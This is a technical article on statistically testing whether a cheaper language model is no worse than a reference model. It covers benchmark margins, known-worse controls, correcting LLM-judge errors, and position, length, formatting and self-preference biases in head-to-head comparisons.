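Adding easy items that both models answer correctly does not weaken a limit on extra errors, such as "at most 10% more errors". If the reference model makes 300 errors on the hard items and the substitute makes 340, the ratio is 1.13 however many easy items the evaluator adds. The limit does become weaker if the evaluator adds items that both models fail. With 1,000 of those, the counts become 1,300 and 1,340, and the ratio falls to 1.03.

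Scores for the previous generation of Anthropic models show both effects. The first three rows below use figures that R&D World (2026) collected in June. The last row uses the July results for the Remote Labor Index reported by 新智元, for which Fable had a budget of $150 per project and Opus had $50.

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap (points) | Opus errors ÷ Fable errors | Fable successes ÷ Opus successes |
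| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 95.0% | 88.6% | 6.4 | 2.28 | 1.07 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder coding) | 80.0% | 69.2% | 10.8 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 83.4% | 1.6 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Remote Labor Index | 16.1% | 8.3% | 7.8 | 1.09 | 1.94 |

The gap in points is wider on the harder coding test, but the error ratio is larger on the easier one, where Opus failed more than twice as often as the other model. The error ratio is nearly useless on the Remote Labor Index, where scores are near the floor. Applied to the observed scores, a limit of 10% more errors would reject Opus on OSWorld-Verified, where it was 1.6 points behind, but accept it on the index, where it completed about half as many projects. When scores are this low, the margin should limit the share of successes lost.

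Margins defined as a percentage increase in errors also require very large tests near the ceiling. For a reference model that scores 99%, a 10% increase in errors lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points. With 1% churn, showing non-inferiority would take about 62,000 items. A developer who cannot run that many items cannot use the benchmark to support the claim.

### A model the test must reject

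The most direct check is to include a model already known to be unacceptably worse and see whether the test detects the difference. The fallback model can often serve as this control. The evidence that it is worse has to come from outside the test, such as from its record on real work. Otherwise, if the test shows no difference, nobody can tell whether the test is insensitive or the control was never worse.

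Iyer and colleagues used something close to such a control. They fixed a 5-point equivalence margin in advance and compared models on 635 rules. GPT-5.3-chat scored 80.6% in the redesigned system, and GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% with the single long prompt. The cheaper system passed because the 90% interval for its loss ran from −3.6 to 2.0 points. GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the study, did not pass. It lost 8.4 points in its best configuration, with an interval from 4.9 to 11.8.

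They take the second result as evidence that 635 rules gave the test enough power. The result supports this because GPT-4.1's whole interval lies above zero, so the same rules and grading detected a real loss. Failing to pass would not be enough on its own, since a test with 20 rules would have failed GPT-4.1 and almost any other model. The test should therefore be required to detect a known-worse model's loss.

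A control that trails by 8 points is also fairly easy to detect. The GPT-5.3-chat system trailed Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 84.1% with the single prompt, by only 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6.4. The difference was not significant by McNemar's test (p = 0.067), but the system qualified as equivalent only with a margin of 7 points, not 5. Iyer and colleagues therefore claim only "near-parity" with Opus.

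The control used by Iyer and colleagues could not show whether the reference model, GPT-5.2, was performing at its best. Schumi and Wittes warn against a similar problem in drug trials, where a new drug is compared with too low a dose of the old one. When GPT-5.2 used the same redesigned system as GPT-5.3-chat, its score rose to 84.1%, which would put GPT-5.3-chat 3.5 points behind. As Iyer and colleagues make clear, the equivalence holds for a customer who would otherwise keep the old prompt, but not for one who could use the redesigned system with either model.

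Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, used a control much closer to the margin. They trained small language models in which a router picks a few of many small subnetworks for each token. They tried five router designs and compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. All ten pairs of designs passed as equivalent at a margin of 0.03 on the test's logarithmic scale, or about 1 unit of perplexity. The control, a larger conventional router, reached a perplexity of 32.76, against 33.93 for the best run of the five designs. It differed by 0.033 on the logarithmic scale, just over the margin.

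This control did better than the others, but for an equivalence claim a difference in either direction can show that the measurement picks up small differences. It does not show that the margin was narrow enough. A router with random settings that never learned anything reached 35.03, only 1.1 units behind the best learned router, so the margin covered nearly the whole benefit of learning, which the FDA would call M1. The weakest of the five designs averaged about 34.65. The random router was run only once, but it was less than half a unit behind that design and might well have passed as equivalent to it.

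The control has to be a model that is actually weaker than the reference model, preferably by slightly more than the margin and in the way that worries the customer. Randomly spoiling some of the reference model's answers tests whether the marking catches errors, but not whether the items are hard enough to expose a weaker model, because a spoiled answer is as visible on an easy question as on a hard one.

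### Eight models near the floor

Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to compare ten models' answers to 62 questions with expert reference answers. They converted the 1-to-5 ratings into a deviation score from 0% (faithful to the reference) to 100%. Eight models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these models passed as equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, and 24 passed with a margin of 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had much lower deviations, 47.0% and 49.4%.

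Aledhari and colleagues call the eight "ceiling models", but a higher deviation means lower quality, so the eight are near the floor in quality. A deviation of 80% corresponds to an average rating of 1.8, between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful". The two better models show that the ratings can reveal large differences, but not that they can separate a poor answer from a worse one, since an answer that already misses the reference can't be rated much lower. A correct answer that differed from the single reference could also be rated near the bottom. Aledhari and colleagues accept that the cluster may reflect a limit of their method.

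The results also depend on the subject. On professional knowledge, Gemini's deviation was 82.7% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick's was 81.7%. On reasoning, Gemini's was 26.3% and Llama's was 80.4%. A test drawn only from professional knowledge would have made Llama look like a fair substitute for Gemini.

Changing the measure had a similar effect. People rated Claude and ChatGPT 33.5 points apart, but the two differed by only 1.2 points on automatic measures of how closely the text resembled the reference. With enough questions and a 2-point margin, an evaluator using only those automatic measures could have declared the two equivalent.

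## When a model does the grading

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but it can't mark a summary or a piece of tax advice that way. Evaluators often give such answers to a judge, a language model that marks each one right or wrong. The judge's mistakes can hide a loss larger than the margin. Judges that choose between two answers also have biases, such as favouring the longer answer, the one shown first or the one written by a related model.

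### How errors shrink the gap

Two rates describe a judge that marks single answers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it marks right, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If a model's true score is *p*, then on average

observed score = TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*)

The last term counts the wrong answers that slip through. If the two rates are the same for both models, subtracting one observed score from the other gives

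observed gap = true gap × (TPR + TNR − 1)

The expression in brackets is Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Both kinds of error favour the weaker model, because it gives more wrong answers for the judge to accept and fewer right answers for the judge to reject.

With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, *J* is 0.7, and a true loss of 2.8 points looks like 1.96. Given enough items, the substitute will often pass at a margin of 2 points. An evaluator who knows *J* can correct for this by shrinking the margin from 2 points to 1.4, but the smaller margin requires more items, and so does the churn added by the judge's errors. Suppose that two models are each right 80% of the time, that their true churn is 10%, and that the judge errs independently on each answer. The observed churn is then about 26%, and a non-inferiority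 test needs about 8,100 items instead of 1,550.

Some judges are much worse than this. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At 96% and 25%, *J* is 0.21, and a 6-point loss would appear as a loss of 1.3 points. Leniency is common in small judges too. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

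### When the rates differ between models

Suppose the reference model is truly right 80% of the time and the substitute 74%. The judge's TPR is 0.9 for both, but its TNR is 0.80 for the reference model and only 0.65 for the substitute, perhaps because the substitute's wrong answers sound more convincing. The observed scores are 76.0% and 75.7%, so a 6-point loss appears as a 0.3-point loss. As with unequal marking rules, adding items would not correct this. If the TNRs were swapped, the judge would exaggerate the loss.

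A grader that agrees with human marks on most answers can still give the wrong difference between two systems, because its error rate may differ between them. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using six styles of prompt. An automatic pipeline flagged answers for unsupported claims. It agreed with a separate rater on 92% of 288 answers, but the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% for one style of prompt to 33% for another. On 300 matched cases, the pipeline measured a difference of 9.3 points between two prompts, compared with 2.3 points from the rater's marks.

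Crayton compared prompts rather than models, and the rater was a language model. The variation in wrong flags could also be due to chance (p = 0.11). But the 7-point error in the comparison was statistically significant, and the same algebra applies when comparing two models.

Design choices can also change which kind of error a judge tends to make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten judge models 600 answers to very hard questions, together with the correct answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, because for 553 of the 600 answers they treated the verdict of at least 90% of the judge set-ups as the truth. A mistake that nearly all the set-ups made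 would therefore have been counted as correct.

Even an error rate of 3.5% is larger than a 2-point margin. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that ordinary tests on raw judge scores report too many false differences. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of false differences was highest when the judge's agreement with people looked "almost perfect".

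### Correcting the score

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that solves the formula for the true score:

true score = (observed score + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the reference model in the example, this gives (0.76 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70, or 80%. For the substitute, it gives (0.757 + 0.65 − 1)/0.55, or 74%, so the full 6-point loss reappears.

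In practice the evaluator has to estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected score as

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *p*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *s* is the observed score on *n* judged answers, *p* is the corrected score, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the calibration set. Judging more answers reduces only the term with *n*. If people have marked 100 right and 100 wrong answers from each model for calibration, the standard error of the corrected difference is 5.9 points even if the judge marks an unlimited number of answers. The 90% interval for the 6-point loss then runs from −3.7 to 15.7.

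Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers. For all but a few values of the true score, intervals based on the judge's raw marks almost never contained it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates were again reliable, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Labelling a few answers of each kind first, and then more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty, can narrow the intervals somewhat.

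Very small calibration sets can produce nonsensical corrected scores. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the titles that models recommended were in a catalogue. Its film calibration set included only three titles from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected scores were below zero.

If the requirement is an absolute limit on one model's failure rate, the evaluator can adjust the limit for the judge's errors instead of correcting the score, as Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Noisy but Valid*. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 10% of good answers. The judge would flag 27.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, and 10,000 judged answers, allowing for uncertainty lowers the highest passing flag rate from 27.5% to about 22%.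 A model that truly fails 17% of the time would have only an even chance of passing.

### Starting from the human marks

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human marks and uses the judge to make them more precise:

estimate = human score on the calibration set + *λ* × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the calibration set)

If the calibration answers happen to be better than the rest, the judge will probably give them higher marks, and the term in brackets adjusts for the difference. The evaluator chooses the weight *λ* to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, *λ* is about zero, so the estimate is roughly the human score, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a number close to zero.

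Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that even the basic version (*λ* = 1) has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. In their simulations of 2,000 answers, of which people marked between 1% and 10%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those with a tuned *λ* when both of the judge's rates were 0.6. On real votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with human labels for 10% of the votes, the tuned method gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

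Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs calibration answers that are representative of the test. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased when the share of right answers differs between the calibration set and the test, provided that the judge's two rates are the same in both.

### One calibration set for two models

Researchers can label just the reference model's answers and reuse the judge's rates for every substitute only if those rates are the same for each substitute as for the reference. If so, the corrected difference is the observed gap divided by *J*. When the gap is near zero, errors in *J* hardly affect the result, so a few hundred labels may be enough.

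Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on MMLU-Pro, whose answer key supplies the true marks. Judges read the reasoning of two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, without their final answers, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and treated Qwen as the existing model, so the shared calibration used only Qwen's labels. The table gives the results for one judge, Mistral Large, with 95% intervals.

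| Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | Mathematics | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, rates from Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, labels for both | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

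In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw marks put Gemma, the better model, 12.7 points behind. Dividing by the judge's *J* for Qwen, 0.38, increased this deficit to 33 points. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the better model behind, by 21.8 points after the shared correction.

The mathematics result is more worrying, because a check on the judge would not have detected the problem. The interval for the difference in *J* between the two models included zero, yet the shared correction still made Gemma appear 9 points worse than a model it had matched. Failing to find a difference between the judge's rates does not show that they are equal, and the same is true of two models' scores.

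The rates would have to be very close. With a *J* of 0.7 and a true score of 80%, a difference of 1.75 points in TPR shifts the corrected gap by 2 points, which is the whole margin. Estimating that difference to within 1.75 points would take about 1,600 labelled correct answers from each model, which is about as many labels as people would need to grade an entire non-inferiority test themselves.

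Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that the rates vary. As a judge, GPT-5.2 had a *J* of 0.46 when it compared Claude with one rival and 0.14 when it compared Claude with either of the other two, although each estimate used fewer than 50 labels.

Labelling both models' answers is much safer, but it did not fully solve the problem in biology. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval did not contain the true lead. The second judge's estimate was too high by a similar amount. Both estimates used the same split of the questions, so one unlucky draw may explain both errors. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution and making a weaker claim.

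### A procedure

An evaluator who needs a judge for a non-inferiority test can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the margin, the judge and its instructions before seeing any scores.
2. Have the judge mark both models' answers to every item.
3. Draw a random sample of the items and have people mark both models' answers to them. The people should not know which model wrote an answer or how the judge marked it. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which may have pulled the human marks towards it.
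4. Report the TPR and TNR for each model separately, with intervals.
5. Correct both scores, using each model's own labels. It is usually best to apply prediction-powered inference to the item-by-item differences, which keeps the benefit of pairing. Arawjo's free software includes paired tests of this kind and requires at least 15 human labels, though a claim with a narrow margin needs far more.
6. Resample the test items and the calibration items thousands of times, always keeping the two models' answers to an item together, and repeat the whole correction each time. The middle 90% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar method for a single judge, with 164 calibration pairs and 10,000 repetitions.
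7. Test the interval against the margin in the usual way.

### When the judge is too weak

A judge with a *J* of zero is useless, and even one with a *J* well above zero may not be worth correcting. Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with using the same human labels to score the model directly. When the judge's two rates are equal, the correction gives a more precise score only if both exceed about 85% for a model that is right half the time, or 89% for one that is right 80% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

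For prediction-powered methods, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's marks and the human ones, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. A judge can meet the 0.4 standard when scoring one model but fail it when comparing two. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, the squared correlation is 0.43 for a model that is right 80% of the time, but 0.19 for the item-by-item differences between two such models with 10% churn. It is lower for the comparison because the models do equally well on most items, and any difference in the judge's marks on those items is an error.

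The next table shows roughly how many human labels a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin and 80% power would need for these two models. The calculation is for the case with no true difference between the models, unlimited judged items and independent judge errors. The right-hand column sets both rates to the average accuracy that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found for judges with access to the correct answers.

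| Method | TPR 0.9, TNR 0.8 | Both rates 0.965 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People mark everything | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | 12,900 | 2,400 |
| Prediction-powered, paired | 2,500 | 1,400 |

The weaker judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about a fifth at best, and with Rogan–Gladen it quadruples that number. The stronger judge reduces it by more than half. A judge may be more useful when the substitute is a compressed copy of the original model. The copy's answers often closely resemble the original's, so the judge will tend to make the same mistakes on both, and the errors will cancel. For other substitutes, an evaluator with a weak judge would do better to have people mark the whole test or to use tasks that a program can check.

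## Head-to-head comparisons and their biases

An evaluator can show a person or a judge model two answers to the same request and ask which is better, instead of marking each answer separately. This method suits letters, summaries and advice, where many different answers can be good. The substitute's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

### Counting wins and ties

Suppose the substitute wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 30 and loses 40. Its score depends on how the evaluator counts the ties:

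| Rule | Substitute's score | Score for two equally good models with 30% ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tie is half a win | 45% | 50% |
| Ties are left out | 43% | 50% |
| "Better or equal" | 60% | 65% |

Reporting how often a substitute is "better or equal" makes it look stronger because every tie counts in its favor. A substitute with 20 wins, 30 ties and 50 losses is better or equal half the time, but its win rate is only 35% if ties count as half a win.

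A non-inferiority claim sets a threshold somewhat below 50%, such as 45%, and requires the whole 90% interval for the win rate to lie above it. That threshold is looser than it looks, because the win rate can fall below 50% by only half the net difference between the models. This happens when a perfect judge compares answers that are either right or wrong and calls a tie whenever both models are right or both are wrong. A win rate of 45% then corresponds to a net difference of 10 points, not 5.

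The same planning formula applies, with the share of decided comparisons replacing churn and a margin of 10 points. If the two models are equally good, showing a win rate above 45% takes about 620 comparisons if there are no ties, or about 400 if 35% are ties.

"Arena" sites such as Chatbot Arena turn users' votes into ratings. They treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of the votes in three arena datasets were draws, but that draws were hardly more frequent between models with similar ratings. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Leaving draws out of the rating updates improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%.

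Easy requests therefore dilute a win rate, much as easy items dilute a net difference. If the substitute ties 95 of 100 comparisons, wins one and loses four, its win rate is 48.5% with ties counted as half a win and 20% with ties excluded. An evaluator should publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses so that readers can calculate both rates.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate counts every loss equally, however serious the error. Suppose a substitute answers 1,000 medical questions, gives a dangerous dose in 20 of them, and loses all 20 comparisons. On the other 980, it writes slightly more pleasantly than the reference model, winning 500 and losing 480. Its overall win rate is 50%, because the small advantage in style offsets the 20 dangerous errors.

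Asking judges how much better the winner is helps a little. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had judges grade each preference as slight (1), clear (2) or decisive (3). But even if a dangerous dose counted three times as much as a clumsy sentence, 60 slight wins would still offset the 20 errors. It is better to set a limit on severe failures and test it separately.

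A win rate is also purely relative, so two useless answers tie just as two excellent ones do.

### Vicuna and the imitation models

The best-known early claim of this kind came from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). The Vicuna team trained Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, for about $300. GPT-4 then compared Vicuna's answers to 80 questions with those of other chatbots, scoring each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, which is the source of the claim that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

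Vicuna's result in the same comparison looks much worse as a win rate. GPT-4 rated Vicuna better than or equal to ChatGPT on 45% of the questions, so its win rate, counting each tie as half a win, was at most 45% and could have been as low as 22.5%. Even at 45%, the 90% interval for 80 questions would run from about 36% to 54%.

A ratio of total scores also makes large differences look small. The original LLaMA-13B scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, a ratio of 74%, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also depended on its opponent, ranging from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca, a weaker model. LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific", but people often repeated the claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality without that qualification.

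Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested such models more thoroughly. They trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers and asked 71 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers saw the answers in random order and did not know which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

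On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the result was very different:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA-13B before imitation training | 20 |
| After training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers | 15 |
| After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

Broad imitation made the model less accurate but much more like ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. ChatGPT itself gave a list again 83% of the time when asked a second time. The imitation model's answers sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT's, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

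These results do not show that distillation always fails. Training on a narrow task closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT, and Gudibande and colleagues tried only fairly simple methods on small models. Cheap models have since become far stronger, and developers often support claims about them with results on tasks that a program can score.

Agreement between judge models and people has also changed. In 2023, GPT-4 and the crowd workers showed the same trends. But when *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones, a judge model preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The same judging method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so agreement on one generation of models is weak evidence of agreement on the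 next.

### Position

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose the substitute deserves to win 40% of comparisons, but in 30% of pairs the judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first. The substitute then gets 28 points (40% of the other 70%) on merit, and the rest depends on the order:

| Order | Substitute's observed win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Substitute always first | 58% |
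| Substitute always second | 28% |
| Random order | 43% |
| Both orders, with a reversed verdict counted as a tie | 43% |

Randomizing or swapping the order removes the tilt towards one model, but it leaves a pull towards 50%:

observed win rate − 50% = (1 − share decided by position) × (true win rate − 50%)

This makes a false finding of "no worse" more likely. With a threshold of 45%, a substitute that truly wins 43% of the time would pass, given enough comparisons. To keep the intended standard, the evaluator would have to raise the threshold to 46.5%. Instead of 620 comparisons, that takes about 880 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, or about 1,260 if it sees each pair in a single random order. Swapping the order is still worth doing because it reduces the number of comparisons needed and shows how often the verdict reverses.

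Measured reversal rates vary widely between judges. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues collected 9,312 verdicts from four open-weight judges and found that the verdict reversed for 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The rate was 42% for Qwen 2.5 and 79% for Gemma 2. Independent random errors alone could not produce a rate above 50%, so the higher rates must reflect a preference for one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders 794 times and the first answer in both orders only once, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position effect.

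The preferred position can also change with the prompt. Zarei and colleagues had judges choose between two summaries of each of 200 news articles, with no ties allowed. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts reversed, and judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias once and apply the same correction to every prompt.

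*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, a bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 in five judges. But the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so "tie" was the obvious verdict, and the result is weak evidence about pairs that differ slightly. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of real pairs when reversed verdicts were counted as ties.

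In Soumik's tests, swapping raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties.

Leaving out the reversed pairs would restore the 40% in the example only if those pairs resemble the rest. If the judge chooses by position when the answers are close, leaving them out exaggerates the difference between the models. Better instructions are a safer remedy. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 reason step by step and score set criteria, its ties after swapping fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Zarei and colleagues found that allowing an "equal" verdict and asking the judge to reflect on each criterion cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. The judge may be more consistent without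 being more accurate, though, and an "equal" verdict on answers that differ in quality still moves the win rate towards 50%.

### Length and formatting

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a bias toward a feature of the answer itself, such as its formatting. Suppose the judge again ignores the content, this time in 20% of pairs, and picks the better-formatted answer, which is always the substitute's. If the substitute's true win rate is 40%, the measured rate is 52% in either order.

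In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winning summaries averaged only about 13 words longer than losing ones. After the team had the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can contain more information.

Soumik separated length from content by padding answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding facts. In another set of pairs, the same content appeared once as plain prose and once in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. Converted to win rates, with ties counted as half, the results were:

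| Judge | Padded answer against the original | Markdown against plain prose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 55% |

An unbiased judge would give 50% throughout. Two human raters chose markdown only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, compared with 73–97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o, so the judges' preference may not be explained by markdown being easier for people to read.

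These biases produce a false finding of "no worse" when the substitute writes longer or more heavily formatted answers than the reference model, and a false finding of "worse" when its answers are shorter. A false "no worse" is a particular risk with distilled models, because format is among the easiest things to imitate. A developer could also raise a model's win rate by training it to write more.

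The usual remedy for length is a length-controlled win rate. The evaluator fits

log-odds that the substitute wins = *a* + *b* × (difference in length)

and then reads off the win rate at a difference of zero, which is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)). In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), this adjustment moved win rates by up to 6 points and never changed which side won. That is reassuring for a ranking, but 6 points is more than the whole distance between 50% and a 45% threshold.

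Length control can also make a worse substitute appear "no worse". If the substitute's answers are shorter because they leave out something important, the formula treats part of the resulting drop in win rate as length bias and removes it. Soumik's judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones 88–100% of the time, and in those cases the longer answer was the better one. The adjustment is also unreliable when one model's answers are nearly always longer, because few comparisons then involve answers of similar length. It makes sense to report both the raw and adjusted win rates and to require both to pass.

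Controlling for length does not correct for a judge's bias toward formatting. Stripping the markup from both answers before judging is easy and removes the visible difference, but it would be wrong to do so if the customer's users see the formatting and benefit from it. Having the judge reason step by step helps less. It reduced the win rate of markdown answers from 88% to 80% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and from 84% to about 75% with Claude Sonnet 4.

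### Answers from the judge or its relatives

Models often judge their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. This comparison is fairer than counting how often a judge picks its own answer, because a strong model may deserve to win. *UDA* (2025) found bias in both directions, with judges' ratings of their own answers ranging from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

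Model judges also tend to give higher scores to other models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues had large models from four families judge small models from the same four families. The small models scored 3.4 to 8.4 points higher with a judge from their own family than with the other three judges, and 6.7 points higher on average. An increase of 6.7 points would make a true win rate of 40% appear to be about 47%, enough to pass a 45% threshold. Familiarity may explain much of the difference, since judges on average assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own family as to a token of text from another family.

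If an AI judge favours models related to it, the direction of the error depends on which model it is related to. A judge related only to the substitute makes a false finding of "no worse" more likely. A judge related only to the reference model makes the test stricter, so a pass is more convincing. If the substitute is a smaller model from the same family as the reference, a judge from that family may favour both, and some of the bias should cancel.

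Hiding the models' names guards against bias from labels, but it leaves each model's style visible. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that changing only the author's label shifted judges' scores, with some judges favouring rivals' labels and others penalising them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, however, revealing the models' identities had little effect on self-preference, reducing it by about 8%. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias.

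### Models trained on the judge's outputs

A distilled substitute may resemble its teacher closely enough to benefit when the teacher is the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then used the teachers to judge the students against each other.

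Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of the win rates from the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other's student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini based on Mistral 7B, the score depended on how the judge was related to the teacher:

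| Judge's relationship to the model that produced the training answers | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The training model was itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Taken at face value, a score of 23.6% means that a student with an average win rate of 40% would get about 49% when judged by its own teacher. Students of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect. The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold, and was largest in the smallest students, which are often the models a customer would switch to to save money.

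The teacher models could not reliably recognize their students' answers, so telling a judge to be impartial is unlikely to help. A trained classifier identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy, which suggests that the students had picked up detectable stylistic features. Having another model rewrite the answers to remove style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

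Li and colleagues also tested remedies on comparisons that humans had judged. GPT-4 was the judge, and its students included models such as Vicuna. GPT-4's errors favoured its students by 17.8 points. Prompting and paraphrasing slightly increased the bias, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. A correction based on a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3, still above a 5-point margin.

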